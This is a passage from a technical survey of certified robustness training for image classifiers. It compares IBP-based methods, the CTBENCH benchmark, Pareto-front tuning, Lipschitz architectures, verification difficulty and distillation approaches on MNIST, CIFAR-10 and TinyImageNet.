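For *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev trained every network with the usual seven-layer architecture and one fixed random seed, whereas earlier papers often reported the best of three runs. They tried to certify each test image with IBP, then CROWN-IBP, and then MN-BaB with a limit of 1,000 seconds. For comparison, they trained networks with two adversarial methods, PGD and the more recent EDAC, which changes the gradient steps so that robustness carries over better to new images.

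Mao, Balauca and Vechev found two faults in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's input by its mean and spread over a batch, the group of images processed together in training. The network's function therefore depends on the batch. In some implementations, the attack used averages from earlier batches while the ordinary loss used the current batch, so the two losses came from slightly different networks and training on a mixture of them did not work properly. The other fault appeared when the code split a batch that was too large for memory, because each part then had its own statistics. The researchers instead compute the statistics once per batch, from the unperturbed images, and use them for everything.

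Correcting these faults let them add some of the ordinary loss to any method. They tuned the share of ordinary loss, the penalty on large weights and each method's own parameters for the highest certified accuracy, with standard accuracy secondary. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results in per cent.

| Training method | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
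| PGD | 88.67 | about 0 | 78.71 | about 0 |
| EDAC | 89.18 | about 0 | 78.95 | about 0 |
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.11 | 48.25 | 32.59 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 35.34 |
| TAPS | 74.44 | 61.27 | 49.96 | 35.25 |
| STAPS | 77.05 | 64.21 | 51.49 | 35.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |

With ordinary training, the same network classifies 91.27% of the test images correctly. MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy at both radii, but its standard accuracy is 12.5 points below that figure at 2/255 and 37 points below it at 8/255. Some of this loss comes from training the network to resist attacks at all, since PGD training lowers accuracy by 2.6 and 12.6 points. The other 9.9 and 24.4 points are only a rough measure of the accuracy lost by making the robustness provable, because the PGD and MTL-IBP networks aren't equally robust.

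Pure IBP training loses 23.8 points of standard accuracy at 2/255, and MTL-IBP recovers almost half of that. At 8/255, IBP loses 42.8 points and MTL-IBP recovers less than a seventh of the loss. Using interval bounds only in part therefore helps much more at the small radius than at the large one.

The loss in accuracy also depends on the dataset. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, ordinary training reaches 99.50% standard accuracy, while MTL-IBP reaches 99.18%, with 98.37% certified. Mao, Balauca and Vechev attribute this small loss to the network having enough capacity for the task. On TinyImageNet at ε = 1/255, the smallest radius of all, standard accuracy still falls from 47.96% to 35.97%, with 27.73% certified.

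The six methods mostly fail on the same images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, none of the six networks could be certified on 5,206 of the 10,000 test images, while all six could be on 2,268. If the networks failed independently, those counts would be about 766 and 18. Mao, Balauca and Vechev suggest that every image has an intrinsic difficulty, and that training might go better if it started with the easy ones. The comparison with independence is weak evidence for intrinsic difficulty, since any two classifiers trained on the same images tend to share mistakes. All six networks also have the same architecture, though on MNIST the overlap extends to a smaller one.

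### The lead of the newer methods

Tuning the old methods as carefully as the new ones removes much of the progress reported at large radii. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the published certified accuracies were 93.10% for IBP and 93.62% for the best newer methods, so IBP left 8.15% more images uncertified (6.90% of the images against 6.38%). *CTBENCH* reports 93.80% for IBP and 93.95% for TAPS, which reduces that difference to 2.48%. The remaining difference may be noise, since over three runs IBP averaged 93.82% and TAPS 93.90%, with standard deviations of about 0.1 points.

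On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best newer method's lead over IBP in certified accuracy fell from 0.47 to 0.13 points. At 2/255, the lead fell from 10.4 to 8.4 points, which is still far too large to be due to chance.

Mao, Balauca and Vechev cannot say how much of the improvement comes from the corrected code and how much from tuning, because the corrections allow settings that did not work before. In the one example they give, IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3, nearly all of the gain came from tuning. The old settings gave 93.18% in the new code, compared with 93.10% in the literature, and tuning raised this to 93.80%.

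One difference remains at 8/255 in *CTBENCH*: MTL-IBP's standard accuracy is 5.8 points higher than IBP's at nearly the same certified accuracy. But *CTBENCH* tuned each method for certified accuracy and reports only one setting per method, so it cannot rule out IBP networks with much better standard accuracy and hardly any loss of certified accuracy.

### Comparing whole trade-offs

Kaulen and colleagues argue that methods should not be compared at a single setting. At 2/255, for example, MTL-IBP's original publication reports higher standard accuracy but lower certified accuracy for the method than *CTBENCH* does. SABR's original result is worse than MTL-IBP's original result on both measures, but its standard accuracy is higher than the one *CTBENCH* reports for MTL-IBP. How SABR compares with MTL-IBP therefore depends on the choice of setting, which most papers do not explain.

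They propose comparing Pareto fronts instead. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good in both standard and certified accuracy and better in one of them. A method's Pareto front consists of the settings that no other setting dominates. Comparing these fronts shows which method is best for someone who needs high standard accuracy, which may well differ from the best method for someone who needs strong guarantees.

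Finding a front by hand would take too long, so Kaulen and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to predict which settings are worth trying next. For each method and benchmark, it tried 300 settings in three separate runs. It could vary almost everything, including the optimiser, the learning rate, the training radius, the strength of the attack and the length of each training phase. To avoid wasting trials on networks too inaccurate to be useful, they required at least 60% standard and 40% certified accuracy at 2/255, and at least 40% standard and 25% certified accuracy at 8/255. They ranked the candidates with fast verifiers, then ran α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier, on those that remained, for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

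The next table shows the *CTBENCH* results on CIFAR-10 alongside those for the settings that Kaulen and colleagues picked from their fronts for comparison. Each cell gives standard and certified accuracy.

| Radius | Method | *CTBENCH* | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
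| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |

CROWN-IBP gains the most, with almost nine points of standard accuracy and four points of certified accuracy at 2/255. Not all of this gain comes from tuning. *CTBENCH* used a faster version of CROWN-IBP that bounds the loss as a whole, whereas Kaulen and colleagues bounded each margin separately on CIFAR-10 because this generally worked better.

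At 2/255, only SABR and MTL-IBP networks are on the Pareto front across all methods. SABR is better where standard accuracy matters more (one of its settings reaches 81.96% standard and 64.11% certified accuracy), and MTL-IBP has slightly the highest certified accuracy. Even with the best tuning, pure IBP is more than eight points behind in certified accuracy and about ten behind in standard accuracy, so poor tuning does not explain the accuracy lost to full IBP training at this radius.

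At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the joint front. With another setting, IBP reaches 52.59% standard and 35.09% certified accuracy, which reduces MTL-IBP's lead in standard accuracy from 5.8 points to 1.6. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled since the first IBP methods. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the methods perform so similarly that the researchers suspect a limit of IBP-based training and advise readers to distrust small improvements there.

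The results at 8/255 do not show that the strong regularisation of IBP is harmless. The IBP networks improved largely because the search gave the ordinary loss more weight, for longer. Gowal and colleagues had mixed the two losses in this way, but later work dropped the ordinary loss. Restoring it reduces the pressure to tighten the bounds, much as the adversarial loss does in MTL-IBP. The tuned "IBP" therefore also relies only partly on interval bounds, which makes it less surprising that it catches up.

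The largest improvements are on TinyImageNet, where MTL-IBP reaches 39.75% standard and 30.67% certified accuracy, about four and three points above *CTBENCH*. Ordinary training of the *CTBENCH* network gives 47.96% standard accuracy, so poor settings caused about a third of the drop in standard accuracy that had seemed to come from certification on this dataset.

### How far to trust the fronts

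The search trained each setting only once, which favours lucky runs. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected settings with three random seeds, some dominated others, which cannot happen on a true Pareto front. The team regards differences smaller than the largest standard deviation, 0.5 points, as insignificant. By that standard, SABR and MTL-IBP are tied in certified accuracy at 2/255.

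The cheap ranking, which puts networks with loose bounds at a disadvantage, is a more serious concern. For the MTL-IBP networks on the front at 2/255, the rank correlation between the cheap verifiers and branch and bound was only 0.33, where 1 means the same order. For the IBP networks at 8/255 it was 1. (The figure of 0.33 covers just ten networks, all of them already selected, so it is itself uncertain.)

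Kaulen and colleagues also chose settings on the test images, as is customary, though they call this practice clearly problematic. To measure how much it inflates the results, they repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing settings. At 2/255, the front chosen on the test images strictly dominated the new one for every method, and at 8/255 it did so almost everywhere. If the networks also had fewer images to train on, that may explain some of the drop.

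Verifying the MTL-IBP front at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and gave nearly the same front. Kaulen and colleagues therefore want the field to aim for networks that are quick to verify, rather than use ever longer time limits to certify a few more images. This would change the answer to the question about regularisation, because a network with loose IBP bounds depends on a slow verifier, and tight bounds become more useful as the time limit shrinks.

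### Robustness lost along with accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers standard accuracy but raises robust accuracy. *Certified defences hurt generalisation* claims that, on realistic vision tasks, certified defences based on convex relaxations are less accurate, less robust and less fair than empirical defences, so their further loss of accuracy brings no gain in robustness. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) pursues the same criticism. It focuses on convex relaxations because, it argues, researchers understand the drawbacks of the main alternative, randomised smoothing, much better.

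*Certified defences hurt generalisation* proposes two causes and supports them with theory and experiments. The first is the large number of relaxed constraints. Every unstable ReLU adds a non-convex constraint to the search for the worst input, and a relaxation replaces it with a looser convex one, so each unstable neuron is another possible source of error. The paradox of certified training suggests that the number of relaxed constraints cannot be the whole explanation.

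The second proposed cause is that perturbations are strongly aligned with the signal, meaning the direction that separates the classes. For example, if one class lies at x₁ = −1 and the other at x₁ = 1, and a perturbation can move x₁ by 0.5, the classes remain 1 apart and a classifier with its boundary at 0 is robust. If a relaxation doubles the apparent size of the perturbation, the classes appear to touch, and the certified loss penalises this classifier even though it is robust. If the perturbation could move only an irrelevant coordinate x₂, the network could ignore x₂ and the overestimate would do no harm. The box used in certified training allows every coordinate to move, so it always includes some movement along the signal.

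*CTBENCH* later checked the claim about robustness with better-tuned methods. The table gives adversarial accuracy in per cent, and the last column shows the certified training method with the highest accuracy.

| Dataset and radius | PGD | EDAC | Best certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.97 | 98.95 | 98.58 (TAPS) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83 | 95.02 | 94.66 (TAPS) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41 | 72.42 | 67.69 (MTL-IBP) |
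| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.93 | 42.48 | 36.11 (SABR) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16 | 33.16 | 28.49 (MTL-IBP) |

Mao, Balauca and Vechev point out that certified training beats PGD training at the large radius on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, however, the lead is only 0.18 points. They tested the adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and the certified ones with PGD and the verifier's own attack. They consider the two evaluations about equally strong, but not to within a fifth of a point.

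The PGD baseline at 8/255 also seems weak. De Palma's PGD-trained network has the same architecture and nearly the same standard accuracy, but it withstood AutoAttack on almost six percentage points more of the images. EDAC beats the best certified method in every row, by about 0.4 points on MNIST and by 4.7 to 6.4 points on the two harder datasets. The criticism therefore holds for colour photographs but barely matters for digits.

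These figures are upper limits, however. At 8/255, certificates determine the SABR network's true robust accuracy to within a point, but the EDAC network's is known only to be at most 42.48%. A better attack could in principle reverse the two networks' ranking, although AutoAttack's good record makes this unlikely.

Certified training can improve some kinds of generalisation. Mao, Balauca and Vechev tested their MNIST networks on MNIST-C, a version of the test set with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise. Certified networks mostly coped better than ordinary ones, with the clear exception of changes in brightness. They did better than adversarially trained networks when only the outlines of the digits remained, and worse when stripes covered the image. The results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images were similar, but a network with 54% standard accuracy on that dataset has much less accuracy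 to lose, so a small drop under corruption does not make it an accurate classifier.

### Certificates without interval bounds

Randomised smoothing avoids interval bounds. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, and a clear majority yields a certificate that holds with high probability. Mao, Balauca and Vechev compared their results with a recent smoothing method designed for box-shaped perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the smoothing method's best certified accuracy was 51.98% at 2/255 and 14.57% at 8/255, far below that of MTL-IBP. Smoothing works best when the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the perturbation. It works badly for a box because the corners are much further from the centre than the faces are, about 55 times as far for a CIFAR-10 image with its 3,072 colour values.

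Lipschitz networks, which do well at 8/255, get their certificates from the architecture instead. Bohang Zhang and colleagues introduced one kind, ℓ∞-distance networks, in 2021. They replace the weighted sum in each neuron with a distance,

output = max over i of |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b,

where wᵢ are the weights and b is a bias. The name comes from the ℓ∞ distance between two points, which is the largest difference in any coordinate.

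If every input moves by at most ε, every |xᵢ − wᵢ| moves by at most ε, and so does the largest of them. The same is true of the next layer, whose inputs have now moved by at most ε, and so on up to the logits. A function with this property is called 1-Lipschitz. The margin between two logits can therefore shrink by at most 2ε, and the prediction is provably robust if

margin at the unperturbed image > 2ε.

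Checking the margin takes one ordinary pass through the network, without branch and bound. With colour values between 0 and 1, the margin must exceed about 0.016 at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and 0.063 at 8/255.

SortNet, which Bohang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, generalises the distance neuron. It sorts the values |xᵢ − wᵢ| from largest to smallest and takes a weighted sum of the sorted list, with the absolute values of the weights adding up to at most 1. Sorting preserves the limit, because if no value moves by more than ε, no entry in the sorted list does either. Putting all the weight on the largest value produces the distance neuron, while other weights let a neuron respond to more than one input.

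### What a limit on sensitivity rules out

When IBP is applied to these networks, the box cannot grow with depth, whatever the weights are, so training does not have to shrink it. A linear layer can widen the box a great deal because it adds errors together, but a neuron in a distance layer takes a maximum, so the outgoing radius is never larger than the largest incoming one.

Distance networks have no equivalent of the sign constraint on ReLU networks with exact bounds. A single distance neuron with w = 0 and b = 0 computes |x|, and one neuron can also compute max(x, y), the function on which the triangle relaxation failed. For inputs above −10, for example, max(x, y) equals max(|x + 10|, |y + 10|) − 10, which IBP bounds exactly.

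IBP bounds need not be tight on distance networks, either. Take x in [−1, 1] and let the hidden values be |x + 2| and |x − 2|. An output neuron with zero weights and no bias returns the larger of the two, 2 + |x|, which ranges over [2, 3]. IBP gives both hidden values and the output the interval [1, 3]. The output interval is twice its true width, so propagation tightness is 0.5. The certificate depends on the box staying small, which does not require the box to be exact.

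The remaining restriction is that a 1-Lipschitz network cannot compute any steeper function, such as x₁ + x₂, which changes by 2ε when both inputs rise by ε. This arguably excludes little that a robust classifier needs. The first layer can have one neuron per training image, with that image as its weights, so that each neuron outputs the distance from the input to its image. A second layer can turn these distances into one logit per class, equal to minus the distance to the nearest training image of that class. (A distance neuron can reverse the sign of its input h, because |h − v| is v − h when v is large.) If training images of different classes always differ by more than 2ε in at least one colour value, every training image has a margin above 2ε. At ε = 8/255, they must differ by more than 16 of the 255 steps in some colour value, as almost any two different photographs do.

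This network has exact certificates for its whole training set and needs only 50,000 hidden neurons for CIFAR-10, whereas the networks constructed in the universal approximation theorems for IBP need exponentially many. The limit on sensitivity therefore does not prevent a network from fitting its training images robustly. But this network classifies new images poorly because it compares them with stored ones by their single largest difference. The hard part is finding a 1-Lipschitz function that also generalises. Training is also awkward because the gradient of a maximum reaches only one input per neuron.

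De Palma describes SortNet as the best 1-Lipschitz architecture for this kind of perturbation. 1-Lipschitz networks outperform ReLU networks only at large radii. At small radii, ReLU networks trained with convex relaxations are the best deterministic defence.

A plausible reason is that the two approaches lose accuracy in different ways. A distance network gives up the ordinary weighted sums that successful image classifiers rely on, at every radius. A ReLU network at 2/255 needs only a small share of IBP in its loss and keeps most of its flexibility, but at 8/255 every successful recipe so far has needed a large share. At that larger radius, the IBP regularisation would reduce accuracy more than the distance architecture does.

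The architecture of 1-Lipschitz networks still restricts them, by limiting how steep the function can be. Unlike IBP training of ReLU networks, however, it does not constrain the signs of the weights or the tightness of the bounds. The success of 1-Lipschitz networks at 8/255 suggests that part of the accuracy ReLU networks lose there comes from combining weighted sums with interval bounds, and that provable robustness does not in itself require that loss.

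## Verification studies: why some robust networks can be certified and others cannot

An ordinary ReLU network has no built-in limit on its sensitivity, so proving its robustness depends on whether a verifier can finish in time. On adversarially trained networks, it usually can't. Mao, Balauca and Vechev gave their verifier 1,000 seconds per image on a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, and it certified none of ten images. The result was the same for every network they trained with PGD or EDAC, in five settings on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. These settings include MNIST at ε = 0.1, where the PGD and EDAC networks both withstood attack on about 99% of the images.

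De Palma's larger test used 500 images per network. On the PGD-trained networks, the verifier certified almost no images for CIFAR-10 and none at 1/255 for ImageNet64, a 1,000-class version of ImageNet with 64 × 64 pixel images. It did certify 17.4% on TinyImageNet at 1/255, even though the training loss contained no interval bounds.

De Palma had trained the TinyImageNet network for longer than the ImageNet64 network (100 epochs instead of 30) and with a penalty on large weights ten times as strong. The datasets also differ, so it is unclear which of these differences made the network easier to verify. Still, verifiers can certify some adversarially trained networks. A test on ten images could also easily miss a certified accuracy of 17.4%, because about one in seven random samples of that size would contain no certifiable image.

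### Loose bounds and stable neurons

Branch and bound can manage without tight interval bounds if there is little to split. Consider the network

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 3), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 3), margin = h₁ + h₂ − 3,

with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The two paths from x₂ cancel, which IBP ignores. It bounds the margin by [−1, 7], although the true range is [1, 5], so propagation tightness is 0.5 and the proof fails. But the input to each ReLU is always at least 1, so neither neuron can switch off. The network is linear over the whole box, and CROWN finds the exact range without splitting anything.

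Unstable neurons do not prevent verification if the interval bounds are tight. For x in [−1, 1], the margin ReLU(x) + 0.5 has an unstable neuron, but IBP gives its exact range, [0.5, 1.5], which proves that the margin is positive. A network can therefore be easy to verify because its interval bounds are tight or because few of its neurons are unstable. IBP training tends to produce both properties, so it is hard to tell which of them verification depends on.

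A network with neither property can produce too many cases for a verifier to check, since each unstable neuron can double the number. A verifier that could bound 1,000 cases per second would get through a million in 1,000 seconds, about enough to split 20 neurons completely. Doubling the time limit would add only one more neuron. Real verifiers do better because they can often drop a case after a few splits.

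An obvious remedy is to train the network so that fewer neurons can switch between active and inactive. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues did this in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2019). De Palma lists their method among the early ones that add a geometric penalty to the adversarial loss. COLT and IBP-R, whose networks have very loose interval bounds, later penalised these unstable neurons too.

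### Counting unstable neurons

Counting a large network's unstable neurons exactly is too hard, so Mao, Balauca and Vechev estimated the number by sampling. They drew 50 random perturbations within the permitted box and recorded which neurons were on for some of them and off for others. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the IBP-trained network had about a third as many unstable neurons as the EDAC-trained one. Adversarial training also left considerably fewer unstable neurons than ordinary training, but certified training always reduced the number further when they tested each network at its own training radius. Training at a larger radius did not necessarily reduce it further. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-10.

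Sampling can miss unstable neurons. For example, if a neuron sums all 784 pixels of an MNIST image with weights of equal size, random changes to the pixels mostly cancel. The largest shift expected in 50 samples is then about 6% of the worst-case shift, so a neuron that switches only under larger shifts would look stable.

This hardly matters for the certified networks, because the sampled share was close to the upper limit that IBP gives. On adversarially trained networks, IBP is usually too loose to give a useful upper limit, so the EDAC-trained network may have more than three times as many unstable neurons as the IBP-trained one. The difference is even larger for a verifier, which must treat every neuron as unstable until it can prove the neuron stable.

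Even a third of the unstable neurons would be far too many to split one by one. If 1% of the neurons in a 100,000-neuron network are unstable, those 1,000 neurons have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ on-off patterns. Fewer unstable neurons probably help mainly because stable ones add no relaxation error, so the bounds become tight enough after fewer splits.

Mao, Balauca and Vechev also measured the share of neurons that are active at the unperturbed image. A neuron that stays inactive throughout the box outputs an interval of zero width, while one that stays active passes on the full width of its input. IBP training therefore encourages neurons to be inactive. Shi and colleagues observed this in 2021 and considered it harmful because it leaves less of the network in use.

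The measurements only partly support that view. On MNIST, 43% of neurons are active after ordinary training. At ε = 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP left fewer neurons active than IBP did, yet had higher standard and certified accuracy. At ε = 0.3, TAPS and MTL-IBP kept more neurons active than at ε = 0.1, while IBP did not. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified methods kept more neurons active at the larger radius, although the adversarial methods did. Having few active neurons is evidently not harmful in itself, but a method that cannot keep more of them active for a harder task may lose accuracy. Dead neurons are also hard to reactivate, so Mao, Balauca and Vechev suggest improving the early phase of training, while the radius is still growing.

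### Learning from an unverifiable teacher

Adversarially trained networks have higher accuracy, but a verifier can rarely certify them. Knowledge distillation can make use of that accuracy by training a student network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher. In CC-Dist, De Palma uses a PGD-trained network as the teacher and trains a student of the same architecture with the CC-IBP loss, which mixes the margins at an attacked point with the IBP margins. The student should gain accuracy from the teacher and verifiability from CC-IBP.

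The student imitates the teacher's features, the outputs of the last hidden layer, from which the final linear layer computes the logits. There are 512 of them in the CIFAR-10 networks. For each image, training proceeds as follows:

1. Attack the student and record its features h at the attacked point.
2. Compute the IBP limits l and u on the student's features over the whole perturbation box.
3. Move both limits towards the attacked features: l′ = (1 − α)h + αl and u′ = (1 − α)h + αu.
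4. Compare l′ and u′ with t, the teacher's features for the unperturbed image, and keep the larger squared difference for each feature.

The complete loss is

CC-IBP loss + β · Σᵢ max { (l′ᵢ − tᵢ)², (u′ᵢ − tᵢ)² },

with the same α in both parts. De Palma sets β to 5 divided by the number of features, so the second part is five times the average squared difference.

Suppose the teacher's value for a feature is 2, the student's value under attack is 1.5, and the IBP limits are 0 and 6. With α = 0.01, the value used at 2/255, the mixed limits are 1.485 and 1.545, and the feature contributes 0.27 to the sum, almost all of it from the difference between the student's and teacher's values. With α = 0.5, the value used at 8/255, the limits are 0.75 and 3.75, and the contribution is 3.06, mostly because the interval is wide. The imitation term therefore also adds pressure to narrow the intervals,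 but this pressure is strong only when α is large.

De Palma proved that as α goes from 0 to 1, the term moves continuously from a lower bound to an upper bound on the largest squared distance between student and teacher features in the box, so it has the same structure as an expressive loss. The table compares CC-Dist with CC-IBP using the same code. The results are percentages averaged over six runs.

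| Dataset and radius | Method | Standard | Adversarial | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.83 | 69.03 | 63.51 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59 | 70.62 | 64.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.13 | 36.06 | 34.89 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18 | 36.40 | 35.05 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 41.31 | 30.00 | 26.45 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.86 | 32.30 | 27.61 |
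| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 26.41 | 16.75 | 13.56 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62 | 18.35 | 14.12 |

At the small radii, distillation improved all three accuracies by more than the uncertainty of the averages. At 8/255, the only clear gain was in standard accuracy. Adding similar terms to other methods had similar effects. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, standard accuracy rose from 79.38% to 81.22% for SABR, from 79.87% to 81.69% for MTL-IBP, and from 79.55% to 80.96% for IBP-R, while their certified accuracies rose by 0.8 to 0.9 points. At 8/255, the certified accuracies of SABR and MTL-IBP fell slightly, by no more than the noise.

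Distillation improves results at 2/255 in De Palma's set-up, but the automatic search by Kaulen and colleagues found a SABR setting that does nearly as well without a teacher. De Palma took α for CIFAR-10 from earlier work instead of searching for it, so distillation may achieve similar results with less computation. It is unknown whether distillation would still help after an equally thorough search.

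### What the student takes over

The next table compares the students from De Palma's first run with their teachers. Adversarial accuracy covers the full test set, but certified accuracy covers only the first 500 images.

| Dataset and radius | Adversarial, teacher | Adversarial, student | Certified, teacher | Certified, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 73.26 | 70.71 | 1.2 | 64.4 |
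| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.62 | 36.80 | 0.0 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 34.17 | 32.30 | 17.4 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 25.34 | 17.87 | 0.0 | 5.6 |

(The first 500 images can be unrepresentative. On all of ImageNet64's test images, the verifier certified 13.96% for the same student.)

At 2/255, the student's accuracy under attack is only 2.6 points lower than its teacher's, yet the verifier can certify most of the student's robustness and almost none of the teacher's. A network of this size can therefore be nearly as robust as an adversarially trained one and still be verifiable. However, the student's standard accuracy is 6.7 points lower than the teacher's at 2/255 and 23 points lower at 8/255.

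De Palma also varied β, the strength of the imitation, on CIFAR-10. At radius 2/255, standard and adversarial accuracy rose steadily with β. Certified accuracy rose at first and then fell steadily, and the share of inputs that CROWN and IBP could certify without branch and bound peaked at a smaller β than certified accuracy did. So strong imitation makes the student harder to verify, much as a small share of IBP does. At 8/255, only intermediate values of β improved standard accuracy, which De Palma attributes to the teacher and student being less alike at that radius.

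At 2/255, CC-IBP reached 79.51% standard and 63.50% certified accuracy without a teacher, 81.55% and 64.60% with a robust teacher, and 81.48% and 62.52% with an ordinarily trained teacher. These are single runs, but they suggest that any accurate teacher can raise standard accuracy, while raising certified accuracy requires features that an attack does not easily disturb.

The interval part of the imitation term seems unimportant at 2/255, so the improvement at this radius does not seem to come from stronger regularisation of the intervals. A version that only compares student and teacher features on the unperturbed image, without any attack or interval bounds, reached 81.52% and 64.50%. A version with the full IBP bounds needed a β ten thousand times smaller and reached only 79.84% and 63.93%.

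A more accurate teacher did not help either. On TinyImageNet, De Palma replaced the usual teacher, which had 47.18% standard accuracy, with a residual network that had 50.90%. The student's standard accuracy fell from 44.08% to 43.03%, and its certified accuracy fell from 27.40% to 26.09%. De Palma had trained the residual network for a shorter time and hopes that longer training would change this result.

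### Distilling outputs instead of features

Melis and colleagues propose a simpler loss, AD-CERT, in which the student imitates the teacher's predicted probabilities:

(1 − α) · KL(teacher at x ‖ student at x′) + α · IBP loss

Here x is the unperturbed image and x′ the attacked one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when the two match. The formula is the same as MTL-IBP's, except that the KL term replaces the adversarial loss. The KL term contains no interval bounds, unlike the imitation term in CC-Dist.

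Melis and colleagues proved that the KL term gives the student the same gradients as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. If the teacher gives the correct class 80% and a rival 10%, the student's best margin between the two is ln 8, or about 2.1. With ordinary labels, the adversarial loss keeps falling however large the margin grows. They argue that a finite target should make the loss smoother, but they do not measure smoothness.

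On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT reached 79.21% standard and 65.08% certified accuracy, compared with 78.82% and 64.41% for MTL-IBP in *CTBENCH*. At 8/255, its certified accuracy averaged 35.78% over three runs, against 35.05% for MTL-IBP, whose results varied by 0.90 points. On TinyImageNet, AD-CERT reached 40.06% standard and 28.19% certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues also claim the best certified accuracy on MNIST, but the lead over TAPS is one test image out of 10,000 at ε = 0.1 and three at ε = 0.3.

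For a direct comparison, they trained both distillation methods in the same code with the same teachers and used the settings chosen for AD-CERT.

| Dataset and radius | Method | Standard | Adversarial | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 68.38 | 65.20 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.04 | 69.97 | 59.80 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.49 | 36.46 | 35.60 |
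| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 54.32 | 35.69 | 34.55 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 41.38 | 30.68 | 27.68 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.79 | 32.66 | 23.57 |

At 2/255, Melis and colleagues attribute a gain of 5.4 points in certified accuracy to the imitation of outputs. That is hard to accept as it stands, because CC-Dist certified 64.60% in De Palma's own experiments. In the new comparison, CC-Dist withstood attack on more images than AD-CERT, but its certified accuracy was ten points below its accuracy under attack, compared with about six in De Palma's runs. The CC-Dist network was therefore hard to verify rather than fragile, and other settings might have corrected this. Melis and colleagues concede that more tuning could narrow the gap and name the teacher as the main remaining difference. The code also differs, since *CTBENCH* takes its batch-normalisation statistics from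 unperturbed images and De Palma takes them from attacked ones.

De Palma had also tried imitating outputs, using a KL term on the margins that CC-IBP mixes. At 2/255 this gave 80.61% standard and 63.65% certified accuracy, worse than imitating features. The two groups reached opposite conclusions but used different losses, so it is still unclear which kind of imitation is better.

The choice of teacher had little effect on AD-CERT's certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues compared two PGD-trained teachers at 8/255. One, trained for 240 epochs, withstood attack on 35.93% of the images, and the other, trained for only 30 epochs with a different optimiser, withstood attack on 42.55%. (*CTBENCH* uses the long schedule, which probably explains its weak PGD baseline at this radius.) The more robust teacher raised the student's certified accuracy only from 35.21% to 35.61%.

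At 8/255, AD-CERT reached 35.37% certified accuracy with an ordinarily trained teacher, compared with 35.85% with its usual teacher and 34.80% for CC-IBP without a teacher. Some of AD-CERT's gain at 8/255 may therefore come from replacing hard labels with probabilities, whether or not the teacher is robust. At 2/255, however, De Palma found that an ordinarily trained teacher reduced certified accuracy.

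### Looser weights or better use of them

Distillation could improve a certified network by weakening the restriction on its weights, or by helping training find better weights under the same restriction. Measuring the students' propagation tightness would help distinguish these explanations, but neither De Palma nor Melis and colleagues report it. Melis and colleagues looked at the share of unstable neurons when choosing α, but they do not report those figures either, so the remaining evidence is indirect.

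Distillation does not remove the need for interval bounds. When Melis and colleagues lowered α on TinyImageNet, standard and adversarial accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply. CC-IBP and MTL-IBP behave the same way without a teacher. At 8/255, CC-Dist and AD-CERT still use an α of 0.5.

The distilled students don't use a smaller share of IBP either. On TinyImageNet, De Palma used a larger interval-bound parameter for the distilled version of each of the four methods than for the original. For CC-IBP, for example, α was 0.003 without a teacher and 0.005 with one. The parameter was also larger for distilled IBP-R on CIFAR-10. But the imitation term also competes with the IBP term, so a larger parameter may only restore the balance between them.

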